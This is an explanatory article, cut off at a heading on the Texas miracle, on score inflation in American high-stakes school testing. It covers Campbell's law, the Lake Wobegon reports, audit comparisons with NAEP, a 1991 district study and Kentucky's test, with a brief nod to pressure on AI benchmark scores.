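# Score inflation under high-stakes testing in education, and what it implies for AI benchmarks

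## What score inflation is and where the idea came from

Education researchers use the term score inflation for an increase in test scores that is larger than the increase in the knowledge or skill that people take the scores to measure. By the 1980s, test scores across the United States had recovered after years of decline, but the size of the recovery depended on the test. RAND's *The Use and Misuse of Test Scores in Reform Debate* contrasts the large upturn in many state and local testing programmes with a much smaller one on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). The federal government gives NAEP to samples of students, and the results have no consequences for their schools.

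A test can cover only a small part of a subject such as eighth-grade mathematics. A test-maker writes perhaps forty or fifty questions, and parents, schools and officials use the scores to draw conclusions about the whole body of knowledge and skill, which specialists call the domain. A score is useful only if students who do well on those questions would do about as well on the thousands of others that the test-maker could have asked. The measurement specialist Daniel Koretz (2015) points out in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that tests usually sample the domain sparsely, so in any given year many important parts of a subject get no questions at all. This does little harm while teachers teach the subject without much regard to the test, but it does more once they know, or can guess, which parts the test covers and have a reason to favour them.

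Suppose a subject has ten equally important topics, a test covers four of them, and students can answer half the questions on every topic. Teachers then shift time towards the four tested topics. Students now answer 80 per cent of questions correctly on those topics, but only 45 per cent on the other six. The test score has risen by 30 points, while mastery of the whole subject has risen by only 9, from 50 to 59 per cent, so 21 of the 30 points are inflation. Under the definition, a gain can be partly real, as it is here, and still mislead anyone who reads it as progress across the subject.

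Because tests use different scales, researchers usually divide a gain by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely students' scores spread around their average. On a test with an SD of 40 points, a 10-point rise in the average is a gain of 0.25 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to about the 60th.

A high-stakes test is one whose results carry consequences, or strong perceived pressure, for students, teachers, schools or officials. Researchers disagree about whether the definition should include perceived pressure. Koretz considers it the essential part, and he notes that the first study to identify inflation empirically, in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure but faced no tangible sanctions. Phelps (2010), in *The Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, a critic of this line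 of research, prefers the definition in the testing profession's 1999 standards, which requires important and direct consequences. The broader definition seems better for studying inflation, since teachers can respond to a newspaper ranking as well as to a law. But it covers a very wide range of pressure, and Phelps is right that writers who use the term loosely can end up comparing unlike things.

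### The early warnings

People have worried about test preparation for nearly as long as standardized tests have existed. In 1918, Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who developed some of the first standardized school tests, recommended that testers find ways to remove the effect of "unfair preparation for the test" (quoted in Haertel and Herman, 2005, *A Historical Perspective on Validity Arguments for Accountability Testing*).

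E. F. Lindquist described the problem more exactly in 1951. He had started the first statewide testing programme in the United States, in Iowa, so he was not hostile to tests. In a passage that Koretz reprints, he predicted that the continued wide use of a test would itself weaken the correlation between scores on the test and the wider performance it was meant to represent. He reasoned that because rewards and penalties follow from scores, the behaviour that the test measures tends "to become the real objective of instruction", and teachers neglect the different behaviour that was the ultimate aim. A good test could therefore become a worse measure without anybody changing a question. Koretz remarks that Lindquist was writing when test results had very few consequences, and publishers sold tests such as the Iowa series mainly to diagnose students' strengths and weaknesses.

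The best-known statement of the problem came from Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make public decisions, the more pressure there is to falsify it, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People now call this Campbell's law, though Campbell wrote of "laws" and was claiming both that the number stops being accurate and that the activity it measures gets worse.

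Campbell's example of police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, shows the difference between his two claims. Police under pressure to raise the rate could fail to record some complaints, which makes the statistic inaccurate. They could also undermine justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar may not have committed. In schools, too, either kind of damage can occur alone. If a school cuts science lessons to make room for mathematics, its mathematics scores may be accurate while its pupils' education suffers. If an official alters answer sheets, the scores are false even if the teaching has not changed. Score inflation concerns Campbell's first claim, about corruption of the measure, although the same decisions by teachers often produce both kinds of damage.

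Campbell applied the idea to schools in a separate remark, milder than his general law. He wrote that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. But when scores become the goal of teaching, the tests "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the process of education. His main school example was an experiment in Texarkana, where private contractors whose fees depended on pupils' score gains turned out to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell described his evidence for the general law as mostly anecdotal. It shows that such corruption happens, but not how often or how large the effect is.

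The British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his original wording. His point is close to Lindquist's failing correlation and covers only the first of Campbell's claims. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. People who evaluate AI models now cite this history because developers, too, are under pressure to raise scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that stand in for much wider abilities.

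Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart, and Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. The dates are consistent with this, since Campbell presented a version of his 1976 paper at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's paper. But Lindquist had described the mechanism for educational tests more than twenty years before either of them.

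### Every state above average

Public attention came much later, through John Cannell, a physician who wondered how West Virginia's third graders could score at the 65th percentile on a national test when the state had the third-lowest college entrance scores in the country. As Cannell (1987) reports in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, his small citizens' group, Friends for Education, wrote to education officials in all 50 states, and all eventually answered. No state fell below the national norm at elementary level on any of the six main commercial tests, apart from an occasional grade or subject. Thirty-two states tested elementary pupils statewide; in the other 18, where districts ran their own testing, the group telephoned the largest districts. Of the 3,503 districts for which it obtained results, 2,857 (82 per cent) were above the norm.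 Cannell believed that the national figure would exceed 90 per cent because the missing districts were mostly in states with stronger schools, which is a reasonable extrapolation.

The result soon became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town in an American radio programme where every child is above average. A report by a southern regional education board, covered in Education Week (1988), reached similar conclusions and called for expanding NAEP to allow comparisons between states. A second report, *How Public Educators Cheat on Standardized Achievement Tests* (Cannell, 1989), added figures for the secondary grades and a survey of how the states kept their tests secure.

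A norm is based on past students' scores, so it can differ from the current average. A publisher gives a new test to one sample of students, the norm group, and sets the 50th percentile at the middle of that group's scores. Schools then compare their own students with that sample for years. Cannell put the usual wait for new norms at eight to ten years, while testing-company officials told Education Week (1987) that it was five to seven. If scores rise before the norms are updated, well over half of current students can be above the norm, and in principle all of them can.

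Publishers argued in their defence that students had improved and the norms had gone out of date. Rothman (1988) reports that one publisher, CTB/McGraw-Hill, found that pupils in grades one to eight who took its Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills in 1987 scored higher than a 1981 comparison group, by about 7 percentile points in reading, 11 in language and 14 in mathematics. These large differences make a good case that the norms were old enough to matter, but they cannot show why scores had risen, because the company measured the improvement with the test whose scores were in dispute. Children whose teachers had grown used to that test would also have outscored the 1981 group.

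Cannell had two explanations of his own. He thought that the norms were too low from the start, partly because norm groups had no special preparation and included more special-education students than schools later tested. As evidence, he pointed to tests with brand-new norms. The sixth edition of the Metropolitan Achievement Test went on sale a year after its norming, too soon for the norms to have gone out of date. Arkansas and Oklahoma immediately scored in the 60th percentile range on it, although neither ranked high on other measures. Cannell also thought that schools had worked the same questions into their lessons year after year. He noted that only three statewide programmes, in California, Maine and Wisconsin, showed no gains in the latest year, and that all three used several forms of a test or tested a different sample of schools each time. But three states are not many, and they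 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

His most striking case is weaker than it looks. In 1986 Washington, D.C., replaced a seventeen-year-old edition of a test with a five-year-old one, and elementary scores dropped by 20 percentile points. Scores could have dropped because teachers had taught the old questions, or because the newer norms were tougher, as they would be if children across the country really had improved. The switch changed both the questions and the norms, so the drop is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

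A test that schools had no reason to practise for could help show whether rising scores reflected real learning. In 1990 Linn, Graue and Sanders compared the trends that states and districts were reporting with trends on NAEP. *Will National Tests Improve Student Learning?*, a 1991 conference paper by Shepard, summarizes their conclusion that scores on the standardized tests appeared to be rising faster than NAEP results could confirm. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and colleagues, 1991) describes the same gains as "partially spurious". Old norms did contribute, and *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)* (Linn, 2001) still lists them among the reasons scores rise, along with repeated use of the same test forms, the exclusion of students and teaching that focuses narrowly on tested skills. Linn adds that a gap between a state's test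 and NAEP casts doubt on the state's claim of progress, though it does not prove NAEP right.

Shepard had already addressed the same question in a 1990 article, whose title asked whether the problem was old norms or teaching the test. She counted 40 of the 50 states as high-stakes because the media ranked their schools or districts by test scores, and state testing officials named media coverage as the most common source of pressure. In the 1991 paper, she attributes most of the inflation to teaching the test in a broad sense, meaning long practice with the kinds of question that appear on it, in the same format. She thinks blatant cheating was a minor cause. Phelps, who blames lax test security instead, objects that all but one of the tests in Cannell's reports would count as low-stakes under the 1999 definition. His objection to the term is fair, but it does not restore the publishers'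 defence, because rising achievement should have shown up on NAEP to much the same degree. The 1990 work could not determine how much of the gains came from old norms and how much from teaching to the test.

### How the stakes rose

The pressure Cannell found was mostly informal, but by then students had begun to face formal consequences. During the 1970s, scores were declining and many Americans believed that a high-school diploma no longer meant much, so states introduced minimum-competency tests of basic skills, which students typically had to pass to graduate. Haertel and Herman count 29 states with such requirements by 1980, most of them begun in 1975 or later. By 1985, 33 states had a test, though only 11 still required students to pass it for a diploma. The tests were set at a low level, probably around eighth grade or below, and in many states pass rates rose quickly from year to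 year. Haertel and Herman find little evidence that the tests improved performance on other exams. They write that the higher pass rates may reflect little more than narrow drill, and possibly weaker students dropping out.

A federal commission's 1983 report, *A Nation at Risk*, turned attention from minimum skills to higher standards, and during the 1990s the consequences of test scores shifted from students to schools. A 1994 federal law required states to adopt demanding standards, test students against them and hold schools accountable for the results. Many states went further. Kentucky, for example, paid rewards to schools and imposed sanctions on them based on how one year's pupils scored compared with earlier ones. According to Linn, legislators kept returning to tests because tests cost little compared with other reforms, can be imposed quickly and produce visible results.

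The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, made a version of this national policy. States that wanted the largest share of federal school aid had to test every student in reading and mathematics each year in grades three to eight, and once in high school. Each state chose its own tests and its own definition of "proficient", but the law required all students to reach that level by 2014, and schools that missed their yearly targets faced increasingly severe penalties. Around 2010, many states began to evaluate individual teachers partly by their students' scores, often with value-added models, which statistically estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' progress.

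In December 2015, Congress replaced the 2002 law with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which kept the yearly tests but dropped the 2014 goal and the fixed series of escalating penalties. States gained much more freedom to decide how to rate schools and what to do about the weakest, provided that their ratings included something besides test scores and graduation rates. The act also stopped the federal government from requiring states to evaluate teachers by test scores. It is still the main federal law on school accountability in 2026, so American schools still test every year, but the stakes vary considerably by state.

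## How researchers test whether a score gain is real

Officials cannot tell from rising scores alone whether students have learned more of a subject or have only become better at one test. They can learn more from an audit test, a second test of the same domain that carries little pressure, so teachers have little reason to prepare students for it. Eighth-graders who really know more mathematics should do better on any reasonable test of eighth-grade mathematics, including one their teachers have never seen. If scores rise on the high-stakes test but hardly move on the audit test, much of the gain is probably specific to the high-stakes test. In Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991), Koretz used NAEP as his example of a test that people do not teach to, and said that when scores go up sharply on the test that matters to people but not on NAEP, "you have to worry about inflated test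 scores."

A researcher first converts both gains to SD units, using the SD of each test's scores in the earlier year. Call the result H for the high-stakes test and A for the audit test. Then:

gap = H − A

share of the gain that fails to generalize = (H − A) ÷ H

Suppose a state's average on its own test rises from 500 to 520, with an SD of 50. The gain, H, is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.40 SD. Over the same years, the state's average on the audit test rises from 280 to 284, with an SD of 40, so A is 0.10 SD. The gap is 0.30 SD, which means 75 per cent of the gain did not generalize. This share can mislead when gains are small. A state that gained 0.04 SD on its own test and 0.01 SD on the audit test would also have a share of 75 per cent, although the gap would be a trivial 0.03 SD. If audit scores fall while the state's scores rise, the share exceeds 100 per cent.

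The gap is only an estimate of inflation. It will be too large if students have learned things that the audit test leaves out, and too small if the two tests are similar enough that some of the preparation for one helps with the other.

Researchers also have to allow for errors in the scores. Luck spreads students' scores more widely than their actual knowledge would, and dividing by this wider spread makes a gain look smaller than it is. Researchers correct for this by dividing the gain by the square root of the test's reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistent its scores are. With a reliability of 0.9, the gain of 0.40 SD becomes 0.42. NAEP's published figures already include a similar correction but state figures do not, so an uncorrected comparison slightly understates the gap when state scores are rising.

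Sampling error matters more, because NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 students per state in each grade and subject. In *Two Watches*, which compares NAEP with state tests between 2009 and 2024, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) put the typical error in a state's two-year NAEP change at about 0.045 SD. That is almost as large as the average gap between state-test and NAEP gains over two years, with state-test gains about 0.05 SD larger. A gap in one state over two years is therefore weak evidence of inflation, and researchers need many states or a longer period to draw firmer conclusions.

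### The 1991 district study

The first study to apply this logic in detail was *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, which Koretz, Linn, Stephen Dunbar and Shepard presented at a conference in 1991. NAEP had no results for individual districts, so the researchers gave their own tests to third-graders in a large, poor urban district. In the median school of their sample, three-quarters of the third-graders received free lunches, and in about half the schools more than 90 per cent of the pupils belonged to minority groups. The researchers promised not to identify the district or its tests. Another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences if anyone recognized it.

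Until the spring of 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's median score. In 1990, after teachers had worked with Test B for four years, the researchers gave Test C again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. They gave other schools, chosen at random from their sample, either a parallel form of Test B, with different questions written to the same plan, or a new test with more open questions.

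The district reported scores as grade equivalents, which give the school year and month at which a score is typical. A score of 4.3 is typical of the third month of grade four. Since the district tested in spring, an average American third-grader would have scored 3.7. The table gives the score of the median school.

| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 (district's last use) | 4.25 | 3.8 |
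| Test B, 1987 (district's first use) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Test C, 1990 (researchers' own testing) | 3.83 | 3.4 |
| Test C, 1990, on newer norms | 3.7 | just above 3.1 |

The district's published mathematics results dropped sharply when the test changed, then recovered by six months in three years. On Test C, however, the 1990 pupils were about four months behind the pupils of 1986, measured against the same norms. To compare Test C with Test B in 1990, the researchers had to put Test C on norms from about the same date as Test B's, which lowered its median to 3.7. After that adjustment, the typical school scored about six months higher on Test B, which its teachers knew, than on Test C, which they had stopped using.

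The 3.7 on Test C in 1990 matches the median school's score in 1987, when Test B was new. If both figures show what the district's third-graders could do on a test that nobody had recently prepared them for, then nearly all the recovery on Test B was inflation. This inference is rough because it compares two different tests, but the numbers make a large real improvement unlikely.

The gap varied greatly from school to school. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored three years and three months lower. Only five scored higher on Test C, none by more than about three months. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extreme differences may come from Test B's grade-equivalent scale, which stretches out high scores. But if inflation differs this much between schools, a district cannot correct for it by subtracting the same number of months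 from every school's result.

School medians come from different groups of pupils, so the researchers also compared the scores of about 750 pupils in 34 schools who had taken both tests in 1990. In mathematics the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C, a difference of 16 percentile points, or seven months in grade equivalents. In vocabulary the difference was 13 percentile points but only two months. In reading it was four percentile points, with no difference in grade equivalents.

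Shepard and two colleagues used the new test to find out how much pupils depended on the format of Test B. They matched its content to Test B, objective by objective, but included open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. These questions are harder however pupils are taught, so a lower raw score alone would not have shown that pupils depended on the format. They therefore gave both tests to pupils in two other districts, neither of which used Test B, and worked out which scores on the two tests corresponded. After this adjustment, pupils in the study district still scored 15 percentile points and seven months lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B. In reading, they scored seven percentile points and three months lower.

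The reading results are less consistent than the mathematics results. Pupils scored four months lower on Test C than the 1986 pupils had, which suggests that the 1986 scores were inflated, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C. The most likely reason is that reading scores on Test B had hardly risen since its introduction, so there was little gain to inflate. This does not explain the three-month deficit on the new test. The average of the school medians, unlike the median school, was also about three months lower on Test C than on Test B.

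Later accounts of the study often give larger round numbers. Shepard's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), for example, reports an eight-month drop in mathematics on Test C. That figure comes from the average of the school medians, and a few very high scores on Test B raised that average. The six-month gap between median schools better describes the typical school.

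### What the parallel form can rule out

Pupils had no reason to care about the researchers' tests, so the researchers worried that lack of effort might explain the low scores. Mainly to check this, they gave pupils a parallel form of Test B a few weeks after the district's own testing. If pupils did not try on tests that did not count, their scores should have dropped on this form too. Scores should also have dropped if teachers had drilled pupils on the actual questions in the district's version.

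Neither drop appeared. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 78th percentile on both forms. In reading, the median pupil was at the 57th percentile on the district's form and the 55th on the parallel form. In vocabulary, the median pupil was at the 61st percentile on the district's form and the 63rd on the parallel form. No difference exceeded one month in grade equivalents. Pupils could evidently apply what they had learned to new questions, as long as the questions closely resembled those on Test B.

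The check has limits. Pupils had just taken a very similar test, and this practice should have raised their scores on the parallel form. It might have cancelled out the effect of low effort, and the researchers say that their design could not separate the two. The sample was also small, at about 135 pupils in each subject, and it scored higher than the district as a whole. Even so, low effort may account for a month or two of the seven-month gap in mathematics, but probably not for most of it. To explain the whole gap, low effort would have to lower scores by about seven months, and a single sitting of Test B would have to raise scores on the parallel form by nearly as much while helping little on the other tests, which is hard to believe.

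The parallel form cannot reveal inflation from teaching to Test B's general content and style, because it shares them. Scores held up on the parallel form's new questions but fell on tests of a different kind, as one would expect if teachers had fitted their lessons to Test B without necessarily knowing its questions. Koretz told Education Week that there was "only one possible explanation," namely this kind of teaching. That was too strong, since the researchers inferred the teaching from scores. But their results are evidence against cheating with the actual questions as the main cause of inflation in this district.

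Phelps draws a different conclusion from the same check. He asks why pupils did no better on Test B than on a version that did not count if Test B really carried high stakes, and what the point of the study was if it carried none. High stakes could still produce equal scores if the pressure fell on teachers. Eight-year-olds may try equally hard on any test an adult gives them, while their teachers, whose schools' results the district publishes, spend the year preparing them for only one. But Phelps is right that the researchers never specified the stakes, and describing the testing programme as "perceived as high-stakes" gives readers little idea of how strong the pressure was.

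He also objects that nobody can replicate a study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests, and that the study never went beyond preliminary findings from one grade. These are fair reasons not to base a general theory on it. The gap in this district is weak evidence of how large the gap is elsewhere, which has to be estimated from later comparisons across whole states.

### Effort on tests without stakes

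Phelps (2017), in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, calls it a fallacy to treat low-stakes tests as a trustworthy check on high-stakes ones, because students who have nothing to gain often do not try. He cites more than a dozen studies of motivation in low-stakes testing. If he is right, a state's own test may measure achievement more accurately than NAEP, whose scores may simply reflect low effort.

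Low effort can lower an audit score, but audit comparisons usually measure changes in scores, which a constant lack of effort does not affect. Suppose indifference lowers a state's average audit score by 0.2 SD in both years. Both averages are too low, but the gain between them is correct. In the invented example above, low effort could explain the whole 0.30 SD gap only if its effect had grown from 0.2 to 0.5 SD between the two years. That could happen if, for instance, students grew tired of being tested, but a critic needs evidence that effort fell, not just that it was low.

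Effort can also rise on the high-stakes test. When a state starts requiring students to pass its test to graduate, they may try harder and score higher even if nobody has learned anything. An audit comparison will count this gain as inflation, and it does fit the definition because scores have risen more than knowledge, but the cause is not teaching to the test. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, lists different changes in motivation on the two tests among the possible reasons why their trends diverge.

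When researchers compare two tests taken in the same year, any difference in effort becomes part of the score gap. Effort could also affect the fall on Test C between 1986, when the test counted, and 1990, when it did not. This is why the parallel form was so important to the 1991 study. Researchers can also place audit questions inside the high-stakes test itself, where students cannot tell which questions count.

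Phelps's work relies on NAEP more than his objection suggests. In the 2017 article he lists NAEP as an example of a test with high security and no inflation. In his 2010 article he used it to correct Cannell's figures for states whose students really were above average. Wisconsin was 20.3 points above the midpoint on its commercial tests and 14 points above the national average on NAEP, so he counted only the remaining 6.3 points as inflation. He admits that the method is rough, but it is still an audit comparison that uses a low-stakes test to measure real achievement.

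### Tests that cover different things

Two mathematics tests may cover quite different material. Phelps compared four states' early-grade standards for data and probability and found that only North Carolina expected third-graders to solve problems with permutations and combinations. He asks why children should do equally well on a test built for someone else's curriculum. Curricula also change over time, so a district might have had good reasons to teach different mathematics in 1990 than in 1986.

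The reply depends on what people want to know from a score. Koretz and his colleagues thought citizens wanted to know about mathematics in general, and doubted that many cared about "mathematics as tested by Test B but not Test C." Phelps suspects that most parents would be satisfied if their children had learned any one coherent curriculum. If a state tells the public only that its pupils have mastered its own published standards, a weak result on material outside those standards is no evidence against that claim. But officials usually say that pupils are better at mathematics or reading, which is a claim about more than one test.

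Researchers can partly check whether content explains a gap. They can write an audit test that covers the same content as the high-stakes test and differs only in the form of its questions, as Shepard and her colleagues did. The large mathematics gap on that test is the best answer to Phelps on this point, although outsiders cannot inspect how well the content matched. Researchers can also sort a state's questions into NAEP's content categories and see whether differences in emphasis account for the differences in trend. Ho cites his own dissertation and a later study he wrote with four colleagues, both of which tried this. Content did not fully explain the gaps in either study, and both report that state questions were hard to fit into categories designed for another test.

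Ho concludes from this that people should expect state and NAEP trends to differ, and he warns against treating one of them as the true one. This is good advice for any single state, but when state gains are larger than NAEP gains in most states, chance differences in content are a poor explanation, since they should favour NAEP about as often. A systematic difference in content could still explain the gap, because teachers are supposed to teach what their state has chosen to test. For that reason, reardon and colleagues say that a consistent gap fits both proper alignment with state standards and inflation. A low audit gain can therefore show that progress was narrow, but not that it was worthless.

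### Norms, populations and dates

Old norms, which publishers blamed for the Lake Wobegon results, can distort any comparison that uses percentile ranks or grade equivalents. Researchers can check for this by converting both tests to norms of about the same age. In the 1991 study, the conversion lowered the mathematics scores on Test C by only a month or two, and it widened the gap with Test B. The conversion also suggests that newer norms explain only a minor part of the drop of more than five months when the district changed tests in 1986–87. Comparisons of gains in SD units avoid the problem because they don't involve a norm group.

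Scores can also change because different students are taking the test. If a district's population grows poorer, audit scores may fall for reasons unrelated to inflation, so the 1991 researchers examined enrolment. Test C scores tended to fall somewhat more at schools whose minority enrolment had grown (the correlations ran from −0.24 to −0.31). But the typical school's minority enrolment had changed by less than two percentage points in four years, which is too little to explain a general decline. Giving two tests to the same pupils eliminates this problem.

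With NAEP, the most common worry of this sort is that schools leave some students out of the sample, often because of disabilities. If a state excludes more low-scoring students than before, its NAEP average rises, and a real gap with the state's own test looks smaller than it is. In Kentucky, the question was whether such exclusions had produced the state's NAEP reading gain between 1994 and 1998. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes how a researcher used the state's high-stakes reading test to check the NAEP result. He compared the fourth-graders excluded in 1998 with similar pupils who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as NAEP had first reported.

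The two gains must also cover the same years and grades, which is often difficult to arrange. For 2003 to 2005, NAEP provided 200 state trends, covering two subjects and two grades in each of 50 states. Ho could match only 82 of them with a usable trend from the state's own test, because many states had changed their test, scale or passing score between the two years, or had not tested the same grade in both. Several well-known reports at the time filled such gaps with results from 2004 or from a neighbouring grade. Ho refused to do this because third-graders and fourth-graders may not improve at the same rate.

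Some mismatches remained even among his 82. NAEP tests in spring, but a few states tested in autumn, when scores reflect the previous year's teaching as much as the current year's. Others tested English language arts, which includes more than the reading NAEP measures.

Test changes are still the largest obstacle. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, only about one state trend in six stayed comparable. To find changes they had missed, reardon and colleagues rechecked the records wherever state and NAEP trends differed by more than 0.15 SD. Someone who expects to find a changed test behind a large gap may read ambiguous records that way and so exclude real inflation. The researchers therefore mixed in cases where the trends nearly agreed and judged all the records without knowing which were which. They found documents showing a few real changes they had missed at first,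 all in cases with large gaps.

### Why pass rates mislead

Under the 2002 law, states reported results mainly as the percentage of students who were "proficient", and journalists and advocacy groups often compared the change in that percentage with the change on NAEP. Ho likens this to comparing the heights of two children on pogo sticks. The change in a pass rate depends both on how much students improved and on how many started just below the passing score.

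Comparing pass rates on a state test and an audit test can suggest inflation where there is none, because the change in a pass rate depends on the cut score. Suppose scores on both tests follow a bell curve and every student improves by 0.2 SD on each. If the state's cut score is at the old average, its pass rate rises from 50 to about 58 per cent. If the audit's cut score is 1.5 SD above the old average, its pass rate rises only from 7 to 10 per cent. A reader who compares the eight-point gain with the three-point gain might wrongly conclude that about three-fifths of the state's gain was inflation. With the cut scores reversed, the same error could hide real inflation.

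The choice of cut score can decide whether a state seems to have improved. Between 2003 and 2005, the change in the share of Arizona fourth graders reaching a given NAEP reading level ranged from a rise of one percentage point to a fall of two, depending on whether the level was basic, proficient or advanced. In *The problem with "proficiency"*, Ho (2008) makes a fuller case against the statistic and the policies based on it.

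Average scores avoid this problem, but they depend on how each test-maker has spaced its scale, and stretching one end of a scale can change the size of a gain. Ho instead uses only the order of students' scores to calculate the probability that a student picked at random from the later year would outscore one picked at random from the earlier year. A probability of 50 per cent means no overall change. He then converts the probability into SD units by finding the distance between two bell curves of equal width that would produce it. A gain of 0.2 SD corresponds to a probability of about 55.6 per cent. With this measure he still found larger gains on state tests than on NAEP, so the misleading statistic had not created the difference.

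States do not publish the probability, but researchers can estimate it if a state reports how many students fall into several performance levels. If 55 per cent of students were proficient in 2003 and 60 per cent in 2005, then 45 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second were below the same cut score, the minimum for proficiency. Each cut score gives one such pair of percentages. Ho required at least three cut scores and drew a smooth curve through the pairs to estimate the percentages at other scores.

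The National Center for Education Statistics used a simpler method in *Comparison Between NAEP and State Reading Assessment Results* (2008). It rescored NAEP to find the percentage of students who would have met each state's own standard, so that both pass rates used an equally difficult cut score. This removes the most obvious unfairness, but it still shows only changes near one point on the scale. If a state improved the results of students close to its passing score while the weakest fell behind, the rescored comparison might miss the decline. Researchers could do no better for states that published only a single pass rate, and Ho had to leave those states out.

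## How large the inflation has been

In the best-known American cases, between half and all of the gain on a high-stakes test did not appear on NAEP. Those cases are not a fair sample of testing programmes. Koretz attributes the shortage of audits to officials, who have often turned away researchers asking to study a state's scores (Cech, 2008, *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*). Most researchers have had to rely on published results, and they have looked hardest at places where scores rose suspiciously fast. Comparisons across many states are less open to this bias, and the most recent one found a much smaller gap.

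### Kentucky's written test

Kentucky replaced its entire school system under a 1990 law, and a new test was central to the plan. *Ky. Student Assessments Called ‘Seriously Flawed’* (Harp, 1995) describes a battery of essays, practical tasks and collected classwork, with no multiple-choice questions. The state began giving it to grades 4, 8 and 12 in 1992. Its designers hoped that teachers who prepared pupils for such a test would spend more time on reading, writing and problem-solving, so that teaching to the test would be good teaching. In 1995 the state distributed $26 million to teachers in schools that had met their improvement targets, and from 1996 the law allowed it to intervene in schools whose scores declined.

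The state test covered much the same skills as NAEP, so Koretz expected scores on the two tests to move roughly together. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while NAEP scores fell slightly. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 77th.

Ronald Hambleton, Koretz and other testing experts made this comparison in a 1995 report for the state legislature. They concluded that the scores were too unreliable to decide which schools deserved rewards or penalties, and that the gains did not match changes on other standardized tests. Thomas Boysen, the state's education commissioner, rejected the claim that the gains were exaggerated and complained that the panel had not said by how much. The comparison with NAEP shows how much, at least for fourth-grade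 reading, where none of the gain carried over and the gap is far too large for sampling error to explain.

However, teaching may not have produced all of it. The panel also found problems with the state's linking, the procedure that puts different years' tests on one scale. If the 1994 test was easier than the 1992 test and the linking didn't correct for this, scores would have risen without any change in the classroom.

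NAEP tested mathematics in Kentucky in 1992 and 1996, which allows a longer comparison. Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998), in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, found that gains on the state test were about four times as large as gains on NAEP. Roughly a quarter of the improvement therefore carried over to NAEP, a larger share than in reading, but most of it remains in doubt.

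In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky educators about the early gains in their schools. The educators attributed the gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

These results count against the idea that better question formats prevent inflation. Many reformers expected inflation to fade once students had to write out their reasoning, because multiple-choice questions invite tricks such as eliminating wrong answers. But the gap between Kentucky's reading gains on its own test and on NAEP was larger than any that researchers had measured on a multiple-choice state test. If the format had been the main cause of inflation, Kentucky's gains should have carried over to NAEP.

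Koretz explains this by predictability. Teachers can inflate scores only if they know something about the coming test, and a written test can be as predictable as any other in its content, style and scoring. Written answers also take longer, so a test has room for fewer questions and usually covers less of the domain. Kentucky matched its test closely to the state's standards, but that was not enough to prevent inflation, and Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, warns policymakers against relying on it alone. Kentucky's results show that a test made up entirely of written and practical work can still produce badly inflated scores. They don't show that format makes no difference, because nobody gave a multiple-choice test there under the same stakes.

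Kentucky's later record is more mixed. Its NAEP score in fourth-grade reading rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but the share of pupils whom schools left out of the sample rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent, according to *Impact of Exclusion Rates on NAEP 1994 to 1998 Grade 4 Reading* (Wise, 1999). The Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky’s Failed Accountability System* attributes the rise in scores to those exclusions and adds that Kentucky's scores on the ACT, a college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s. The ACT is a poor audit test because most students who take it hope to go to college, and Hoff reported that the NAEP gain remained after a researcher adjusted for the exclusions. Kentucky's fourth graders probably did read somewhat better by 1998, but that does not vindicate the state's reported gains for 1992 to 1994, when NAEP showed no improvement.

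Kentucky's state test scores became even harder to interpret in 1997, when the state moved some tests to different grades. Fifth graders, for instance, took subject tests that fourth graders had taken before. *Delay Test Cycle, Researchers Urge Kentucky* (Lawton, 1998) reports that, according to a study for the legislature, the change had "almost certainly" inflated scores. The comparisons with NAEP in reading and mathematics both end before this change.

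### The Texas miracle

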